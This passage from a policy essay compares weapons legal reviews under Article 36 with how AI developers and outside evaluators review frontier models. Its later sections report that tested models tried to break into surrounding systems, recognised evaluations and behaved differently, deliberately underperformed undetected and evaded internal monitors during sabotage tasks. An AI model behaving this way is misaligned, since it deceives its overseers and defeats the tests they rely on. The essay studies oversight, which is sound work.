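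Article 36 therefore lets the user of a weapon do its own review, but doesn't let it rely on the manufacturer's word. An AI developer can be in either position. If it uses its own model inside the company, it is both maker and user, much like a state that builds weapons for its own army. If it sells access to the model, it is the manufacturer, and its view that the model is safe is the kind of assurance the Dutch commission would not accept. The precedent therefore supports developer-run review more strongly for internal deployment than for release. A developer's review before release is still useful. Lawand and colleagues want states that produce weapons to review them even when the weapons are for export, and the buyer then makes a second review.

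### A defence ministry buys a model

Suppose the Dutch army wants a frontier model to sort through drone footage and suggest targets. According to the developer's system card, the model stayed below the company's thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, its safeguards withstood attempts to get around them, and outside evaluators found no serious problem.

Most of this concerns misuse by strangers, but the commission has to decide whether soldiers could lawfully use the model to choose whom to attack. A model that does not answer questions about nerve agents might still misidentify a farmer with a spade as a fighter with a rifle.

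The card could still give the working group some idea of the model's abilities and known faults, and of which version the developer had tested. The group could then ask for what was missing and draw up its own tests, using footage like the army's. The army could run those tests itself or ask an independent institute or the developer to run them. The commission would give no weight as proof to a claim in the sales brochure that the model complied with international humanitarian law. If the British had already approved the same model for the same task, the Dutch could ask for their reasoning and take it into account. British lawyers would start a new review even if the Dutch had approved the model first.

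The developer might refuse to hand over details of the training data or the model's design. McClelland describes the same difficulty with weapons bought abroad, whose sellers hold back scientific information to protect trade secrets or national security. If a seller does this, the ministry can decline to buy the weapon.

Most customers, such as hospitals and small software companies, have no duty under Article 36 to review a model they buy access to, and probably have no staff who could test it for dangerous abilities. Besides, the people most at risk from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon are not its customers. For most of the dangers listed in a system card, then, no later buyer will repeat the review, so any second opinion has to come before release.

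### Who reviews frontier models today

The developer gives the first opinion. Its employees run the tests, and its executives decide how to respond to the results, as the two officials named in Meta's framework do. Outside testers contribute evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as a supplement to the company's own evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. Outside groups examined whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

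Two governments have institutes that do such testing. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and used to be called the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the institute access to their new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, published their first joint evaluation, which covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute later authorised Scale AI, a company that sells data for training models, to test models on its behalf. Developers who used that service could choose whether to share the results with governments.

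The British institute also relies on developers' cooperation. Both institutes helped test OpenAI's model o3, as did METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI says the outside testers received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Access to the final candidates was an improvement on the testing of GPT-4 by ARC, from which METR grew. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage saying that ARC would still have to test the final version before anyone could reliably judge its risks. METR described its early work with developers as "informal" pilots, for which companies had given it some access and free computing time.

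CAISI's arrangement remains voluntary, and Sexton points out that a developer can walk away at any time. Sexton also puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little to assess models reliably and systematically. METR, a private non-profit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is nearly five times CAISI's budget, though METR may spend it over several years.

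By 2026, METR had much deeper access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR gave each developer a private report, and the developer approved which confidential facts METR could publish. The exercise covered whole companies and was not tied to a forthcoming release, so it could include models that would never reach the public.

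METR has also reviewed a developer's review. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages that are missing from the public version. It also saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This resembles the work of the second British lawyer, who checks a colleague's review before it goes out. But the British advice needs that lawyer's signature, while Anthropic could have gone ahead without METR's agreement.

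### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

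The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

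Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Anthropic's terms in the table come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's terms come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

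| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Six METR employees | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce; in many cases OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Varies by assignment; may include unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | At Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
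| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat METR as they would a colleague | Apollo and Transluce speak to people whom OpenAI has approved |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can object publicly without revealing that information. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects don't see the evaluators' work.

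Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may later give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

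The consulting company Accenture raises a more awkward question about independence. In September, Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a damaging report would put their business partnership at risk.

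OpenAI gave its assessors separate jobs. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI has not asked any of them to judge whether a particular model is fit for release.

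NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had offered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

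The criticism is justified with regard to the promise, since an employee who could discuss work only with listed colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would not have normal access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers all four assessors credible, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less than the pledge, and didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does call the four assessors a pilot, so the terms may improve.

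Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and are bound to cooperate with them only by a promise.

### The case for in-house review and the case against

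Developers' own employees have the best access. They can examine a model at any time during training, talk to the people who built it and repeat a test the same afternoon. Outsiders often have to work from what they can collect in a short visit. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit were initially given two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

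That visit shows how much a lack of time and access limits a reviewer, but OpenAI could have given the investigators both. The six METR employees at Anthropic have offices and company computers, and they have no four-month limit like Apollo's, so these problems may hinder them much less.

Developers also have an advantage in expertise, though a smaller one. Their engineers know the model best, but a biologist may be better at judging whether its advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators bring such specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model. In-house staff can generally work faster, because they don't have to negotiate a contract or clear each disclosure.

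Secrecy is another reason to keep reviews in-house, and one that weapons lawyers have cited. Some delegates to the 1970s conference that drafted the Protocol wanted an international committee to review weapons. McClelland argued against a central agency partly because procurement differs from state to state, but mostly because states would have to show outsiders how their weapons perform, which he wrote "simply will not happen". AI developers have similar worries about their models, and information can leak from evaluators. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Even so, Anthropic has let six outsiders read most of its internal information, which is more than McClelland thought any state would allow.

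The main argument against in-house review is that the reviewer's employer profits from a favourable answer. A defence ministry also wants its weapons approved, but a British reviewing lawyer earns the same salary whether or not the army gets the weapon. AI developers commonly pay employees partly in shares, and Reuters reports that the leading developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding shares would presumably disqualify much of its safety staff. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that critics compare the present system to asking the largest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

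Commercial pressure can also affect what employees tell outsiders. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But employees who think they might be fired for talking to an evaluator will tell the evaluator less, even if they are mistaken.

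The best argument for in-house review is the developer's access to the model, but the strongest objection is that the people making the decision would have a stake in the release. The developer's employees could run most of the tests and leave the conclusion to someone without that stake. The Dutch weapons commission already works this way when it sets the requirements for a test and lets the manufacturer carry it out.

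### The Third Way proposal

Mike Sexton of Third Way, an American think tank, would take the release decision away from developers. His August 2026 memo begins with a case in which the government intervened without a proper review. On 12 June, it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton argues that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently despite its similar abilities, and that such decisions look political even if they are not.

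Under the mandatory vetting he proposes, a reviewer would have to decide whether each model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not be released. Any decision would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies, publish as much as they could, and continue their work after release. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get access to new models before the public.

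Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. One is CAISI, which could obtain classified information more easily than a private company and would have clear authority. Its drawbacks are that government agencies can take years over decisions, while developers release models every few months, and that a president could misuse the power to block a release. (Sexton writes that he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, but a CAISI that could fail a model would have one. His answer is that the government already has a veto in practice, as Fable 5 showed.)

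The other possibility is a government-licensed private auditor, which Sexton calls an Independent Verification Organization. Private auditors might work faster and be harder for a president to influence. However, the developers would pay them, and Sexton accepts that they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. He also objects that the bills before Congress to create such auditors don't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

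Review by CAISI or by a private auditor would satisfy the principle that a review should not rely on the manufacturer's word alone. CAISI fits the weapons precedent better because it is a public body that would earn nothing from the release. A private auditor would be in much the same position as Accenture at Anthropic unless someone other than the developer chose it. Congress could have the government assign an auditor to each developer and collect the fees, much as the Swedish government, rather than the armed forces, appoints the members of the weapons delegation. McClelland's objections to an international agency are weak when applied to either option, since defence ministries already see confidential information from their suppliers.

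British practice also partly addresses the problem of slow agencies, because the reviewing lawyer starts before the weapon is finished. A CAISI team could likewise follow a frontier model through development and have most of its questions answered by the time the developer wanted to release it. That would take far more people than CAISI can afford, because it would have to follow several developers at once. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, even if private auditors do the vetting.

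## What the reviewer decides, and on what evidence

A weapons reviewer must determine whether international law allows the state to use the weapon, while an AI developer must judge how dangerous its model's abilities are and whether its safeguards are good enough. Both can reach similar verdicts (yes, no, or yes within limits). Buchan stresses how narrow the weapons reviewer's question is. Other people decide whether the weapon works well, whether it is worth the money and whether using it would be ethical.

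### The legal test, step by step

Reviewers apply the test to any weapon in the same order as for the rifle round, starting with specific bans. Lawand and colleagues list bans on poison, on biological and chemical weapons, and on weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, among others. Such bans can be narrow. The one on blinding lasers covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so it would not cover a rangefinder that might damage a soldier's eyes. British and Norwegian reviewers also consider rules that are likely to bind their state soon, because a new treaty could make an expensive purchase useless.

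Reviewers next apply the general rules, including the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects enemy soldiers. They use medical evidence such as the size of the wound, how many victims are likely to die on the battlefield or later in hospital, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the survivors. States disagree about how to judge whether suffering is unnecessary. Many compare the injury with the military advantage, while some also ask whether a less harmful weapon could serve the same purpose.

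Another general rule protects civilians by forbidding weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that their users cannot aim them at a specific military target or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. An accurate rifle passes this test, even though a soldier can fire it into a crowd. A separate rule forbids weapons that are likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

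Some rules depend on circumstances that nobody knows at the time of the review. The rule of proportionality, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ban on indiscriminate attacks also depends on the situation. In Buchan's example, a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because the trees rustle probably breaks the law, while one who fires into it after intelligence reports of a planned attack from there probably does not.

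A reviewer can't settle cases like these in advance, but can see when a weapon will make the rules harder to follow. If a weapon destroys everything over a wide area, its users will struggle to attack a target in a town lawfully. Lawand and colleagues want the reviewer to attach conditions to the approval of such a weapon. Buchan would have the reviewer do the same under human rights law. For example, if an army plans to use AI for mass surveillance, the reviewer could tell commanders to consider how to limit the surveillance's scope, duration and intensity.

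Buchan and the ICRC disagree about weapons that no existing rule covers. Lawand and colleagues, writing for the ICRC, would find such a weapon unlawful if it violated the Martens clause's standards of humanity or public conscience. Buchan thinks states have not accepted the clause as a rule in its own right, and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules. The disagreement matters for weapons that select human targets on their own, because under the ICRC's reading a reviewer could reject one on grounds of public conscience even if no treaty banned it.

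### Normal use and misuse

The reviewer applies these rules to the weapon's normal or expected use, which can go beyond its intended use. Lawand and colleagues write that a weapon's legality depends on how soldiers are likely to use it on the battlefield as well as on its design and purpose. An army that planned to issue a flamethrower to infantry for attacking bunkers could not get it through review by describing it as a tool for clearing undergrowth.

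The danger can also come from the intended use. Where's Daddy?, the Israeli software that tracks suspected fighters to their homes, is working as designed when it leads to a strike on a house with a family inside. Buchan argues that reviewers must warn commanders of this risk and require them to estimate the harm to civilians carefully before each attack. Reviewers should also tell them to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive munition.

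Misuse by the public, which is central to a developer's review, might count as expected use under the ICRC's test, because a company that offers a model to millions of people can be sure that some will ask for help with an attack.

OpenAI also plans for a danger that fits neither category, in which a model takes harmful action no user asked for. Weapons reviewers would probably treat this as a question of reliability, since they already examine failure rates and whether a weapon's effects stay under control. The ICRC argued in 2019 that an AI weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature.

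### An incendiary weapon, approved with limits

Suppose an army wants an autonomous drone that sets fire to fuel depots and parked vehicles. No rule bans incendiary weapons outright, so the drone passes the first step. But a 1980 protocol restricts their use. States that have joined it may not, for example, drop incendiaries from the air on a military target inside a concentration of civilians.

Buchan argues that the rule against unnecessary suffering also prohibits using incendiary weapons against people, but not against objects, since objects cannot suffer. He concludes that the reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures, or vehicles with nobody present. Lawand and colleagues give a slightly looser version of the rule, which allows use against people unless a less harmful weapon could feasibly put them out of action. A state that followed this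 version could write the exception into its approval.

Orders to soldiers may achieve little here, because the drone picks the target. If its sensors can't tell an empty lorry from an occupied one, the army needs better sensors, a person to check each target, or a different weapon.

Test results can help the reviewer decide what limits to set on a weapon's use. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

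An AI developer can't give orders to its customers. Its terms of service can forbid people to plan attacks with its model, but someone who is planning an attack will ignore them. The developer therefore has to build most of its limits into the model or control who gets access.

### How developers test for a threshold

A developer first has to find out whether its model has reached a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes three common methods:

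- **Relative assessment:** The developer compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe.
- **Bottleneck assessment:** The developer tests whether the model can supply a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
- **Threat simulation:** People work through a large part of an attack scenario, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares how often they succeed.

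In principle, a developer can start with a relative assessment and move on to the more demanding methods only if it can't show that the model is below the threshold, but developers often run several kinds of test at once. They also have to make sure that a low score reflects a lack of ability, since a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it.

If the model has reached the threshold, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Two decisions from September 2026 are examples of this.

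### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for a model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, while CB-2 covers novel ones and requires much greater ability. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A weapons reviewer would call this a conditional approval, because the company could release the model with safeguards suited to CB-1.

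Anthropic had given the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 5, the same rating in July. It wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. With this wording, a developer can apply safeguards without first proving that the model could help someone build a weapon.

The July system card also shows a weakness of relative assessment. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, the risk that the model itself would act against people's intentions, as very low. One reason was that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. On 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk from its newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. If Anthropic had been too confident about Fable 5, it had probably repeated the mistake with Opus 5.

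### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

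Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and turned an ordinary user account into one with full control of an operating system.

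OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves much to the company's judgement.

OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard and released the model on 3 September. It had compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests:

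| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of forbidden cyber requests that the model refused when testers tried to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests in which the model tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard or impossible task | 56% | 0% |
| Warnings about more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

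The second test copied the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, though it later shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

At first, OpenAI offered Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later for people who defend computer systems. This is close to the case of the incendiary drone, where the reviewer approves one use and forbids another. But OpenAI's restriction depends on software working as planned. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests in the first test, so OpenAI added more safeguards, including classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests and answers) and automatic monitoring.

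These layers can also stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Limits on an incendiary weapon inconvenience only the army that wants it, but a developer's limits affect customers who have done nothing wrong, which gives the developer a commercial reason to loosen them.

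### Who writes the standard

Developers, unlike weapons reviewers, can change the standard they apply, as Meta did with its framework. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, describes another change, which Anthropic called a clarification. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of its framework, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

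ConductAtlas took the change from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 twelve days later. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The new wording may only express what Anthropic had always meant, but it reads as a harder threshold to meet, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Mythos 5 would have stayed below the old one.

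OpenAI still placed Astra at the Critical level while it was rewriting its own framework, so a company that can change its thresholds doesn't always reach the verdict that suits it.

Weapons reviewers have some freedom too, although they may not decide that attacks on civilians are lawful. Each state interprets "unnecessary suffering" for itself, and the reviewer works for that state. According to the ICRC, international humanitarian law is also unclear about how predictable and reliable an AI weapon has to be. If a system mistakes civilians for soldiers in 2% of tests, the reviewer has to decide whether that is acceptable, much as a developer decides when a risk is low enough.

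### What test data can prove about AI

Weapons reviewers and developers both depend on test results. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, note that contracts and trade secrets can keep a manufacturer's performance data from reviewers.

Further tests of a bullet usually make the reviewer more certain. Buchan gives four reasons why further tests may not do the same for AI. Three of them (unexplained behaviour, poor training data and learning after approval) also make early reviews difficult. Even if a system tells soldiers from civilians very accurately in tests, its success may be "more luck than judgement" when nobody can explain how it does so.

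The fourth is deliberate attack. An enemy could hack a system and reprogram it to attack civilians, or alter what the system sees. For example, someone might change the appearance of a school bus so that the system treats it as a military transport vehicle. AI developers face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. A developer can test every jailbreak it knows about and still miss one that someone invents later.

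Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts. If they can't satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to limit it to defensive use, to stable surroundings or to constant, direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject it. OpenAI did something similar when it delayed parts of Astra's development because it could not rule out the Critical level. Developers could apply the same rule to every threshold by treating an unclear result as reaching it.

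### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models present another difficulty, which Buchan does not list. Unlike a missile, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a model at different points in an OpenAI training run and measured how often its written reasoning mentioned that it was in a test. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run. The model could have recognised tests more often than this, because it may not always have written that it had done so. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness changed the behaviour they were trying to measure. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed they were in a test than when they did not.

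Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. For example, Astra scored 0% in the break-in test, but a reviewer can't tell from the score alone whether the model left the surrounding systems alone because it respects limits or because it recognised the bait. The simulation with ordinary coding tasks may be more informative, since a model should find it harder to recognise everyday work as a test.

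OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, gives further reason for caution. The company found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

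Astra mostly did these things when instructed to, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for capability thresholds, because the developer has to know whether a model that scores below one lacks the ability or is holding back. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking alignment that don't rely on reading a model's reasoning.

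### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Some tests may overstate the danger. A model can answer difficult questions about virology, but a novice who follows its advice still has to keep cells alive and handle small volumes of liquid accurately. The research organisation Active Site studied this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026.

The trial ran from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

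The AI group did better in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

A developer that relied only on written biology tests might therefore overestimate how much its model helps a novice. But the trial can't show that the models were harmless. Only about nine people completed the process, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the estimated range includes effects that would more than double the success rate. The trial also has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams trying to replace rare expertise.

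The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the stronger models of 2026. Developers in general have trouble getting evidence quickly. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, discusses the company's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May, more than three months before Anthropic published its results for Mythos 5.1.

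The Frontier Model Forum describes the same trade-off. Automated tests are quick but often incomplete, while studies with human participants take longer and provide better evidence about real risks. An army can wait for a study of a bullet's wounds because the bullet will not change in the meantime. An AI developer that waited for a trial like Active Site's would have to delay its model's release for months. It could avoid the delay by assuming the model had reached the threshold and applying the stronger safeguards from the start, then relaxing them if the trial showed little risk.

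## When an update needs a new review

A weapons review covers the weapon as the lawyers examined it. If an army later changes the weapon's ammunition or rewrites its software, someone has to decide whether the old approval still holds. An army may face that decision once in the life of a rifle, but perhaps every week for an AI-driven drone. AI developers have the same problem whenever they retrain a model, loosen its safeguards or connect it to a new tool.

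### When a changed weapon counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but the treaty does not define when a modified weapon becomes new. Under the ICRC's Guide, a weapon is new if a modification "alters its function", or if it is modified after passing a review. Buchan, who quotes that passage, thinks only a material change makes an existing weapon new. The UK Ministry of Defence reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability.

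If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and the US Army's National Security Law Division has to review the weapon again. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe this rule in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A broader Defense Department directive requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. For AI systems, Vestner and Borgesano suggest borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. That standard calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that don't change a weapon's operational effects.

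Buchan illustrates the material-change test with two examples. In one, a state uses AI software to defend its computer networks from the inside, then modifies the software to strike back at attackers on their own networks. The state needs a new review because software that only protected its owner now engages an enemy. In the other, engineers make an AI drone smaller and lighter so that it uses less fuel. Buchan would not require a new review because the drone works as it did before.

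| Test | What calls for a new review | Likely result for the lighter drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC's Guide | A change of function, or any modification after an earlier review | Review, on a literal reading |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Any change in use or capability | Review, if the drone can now fly further |
| US Army | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Probably no review |
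| Tallinn Manual 2.0 | A significant change | Probably no review |
| Buchan | A material change | No review |

If the drone burns less fuel, it can stay in the air longer or fly further, perhaps over a town that the old version could not reach, so the change is harder to judge than it looks. British lawyers might need only an hour to decide that it makes no legal difference, but they would have to check. Under Buchan's test, someone has to judge whether the change is material before the lawyers see it, and that person will often be an engineer on the project.

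A weapon can also need a new review without being modified. British lawyers may review novel uses of existing equipment, which would cover a survey drone that soldiers start using to drop grenades. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change. If governments agree the treaty on autonomous weapons they are considering, its parties may have to re-examine systems they approved years earlier. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, working with the campaign group Article 36, looked at how other fields regulate products and suggested that new evidence that a weapon causes harm should also trigger a review.

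None of the tests in the table deals expressly with a series of small changes. Six updates that each extend a missile's range by 10% may look insignificant one at a time, but together they extend it by 77%. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each version with the last one they reviewed instead of the last one in service.

### Weapons that learn in service

Some weapons could change without anyone deciding to change them. Engineers can end a system's training before it enters service, which gives reviewers a fixed product to examine. Or they can let it keep learning in the field, where it may develop behaviour that no earlier test revealed.

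Australia's published guide extends the legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, from the first idea to their time in service. Buchan rejects this position, citing the guide and an article by the legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders as examples of it. He argues that Article 36 covers new weapons and that an existing weapon becomes new only through a material change, so a state has no duty to keep reviewing it between such changes.

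Buchan's reading fits the word "new" well, but applying his rule to a learning weapon would require nearly continuous monitoring. Engineers know when they have modified a weapon and can tell the lawyers, but when a weapon modifies itself, nobody knows until someone checks. A state that didn't check might first learn of a material change from a strike on the wrong target. In practice, the two sides may differ mainly over who does the checking. Australia would continue the legal review throughout, while Buchan's rule would let engineers monitor the weapon and call the lawyers when its behaviour changed.

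Reviewing a weapon at intervals in the field raises a legal difficulty too. Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them, but a weapon that learns between reviews may fight for days in a way that nobody has reviewed. Some scholars therefore accept field reviews only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review, and if engineers restrict its learning to that range. They also require tighter restrictions on weapons that could do more harm by learning the wrong thing.

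Suppose an autonomous gun learns to hit moving vehicles by aiming slightly ahead of them. It is doing what the reviewer approved, but more accurately, so it needs no new review. Then it learns to take shots closer to civilians than the reviewer had assumed, because those shots often succeed. Its goal is the same, but the danger to civilians has grown, so a person has to decide whether the law still permits its use. Engineers could prevent this by fixing a minimum distance from civilians and letting the gun learn only how to aim.

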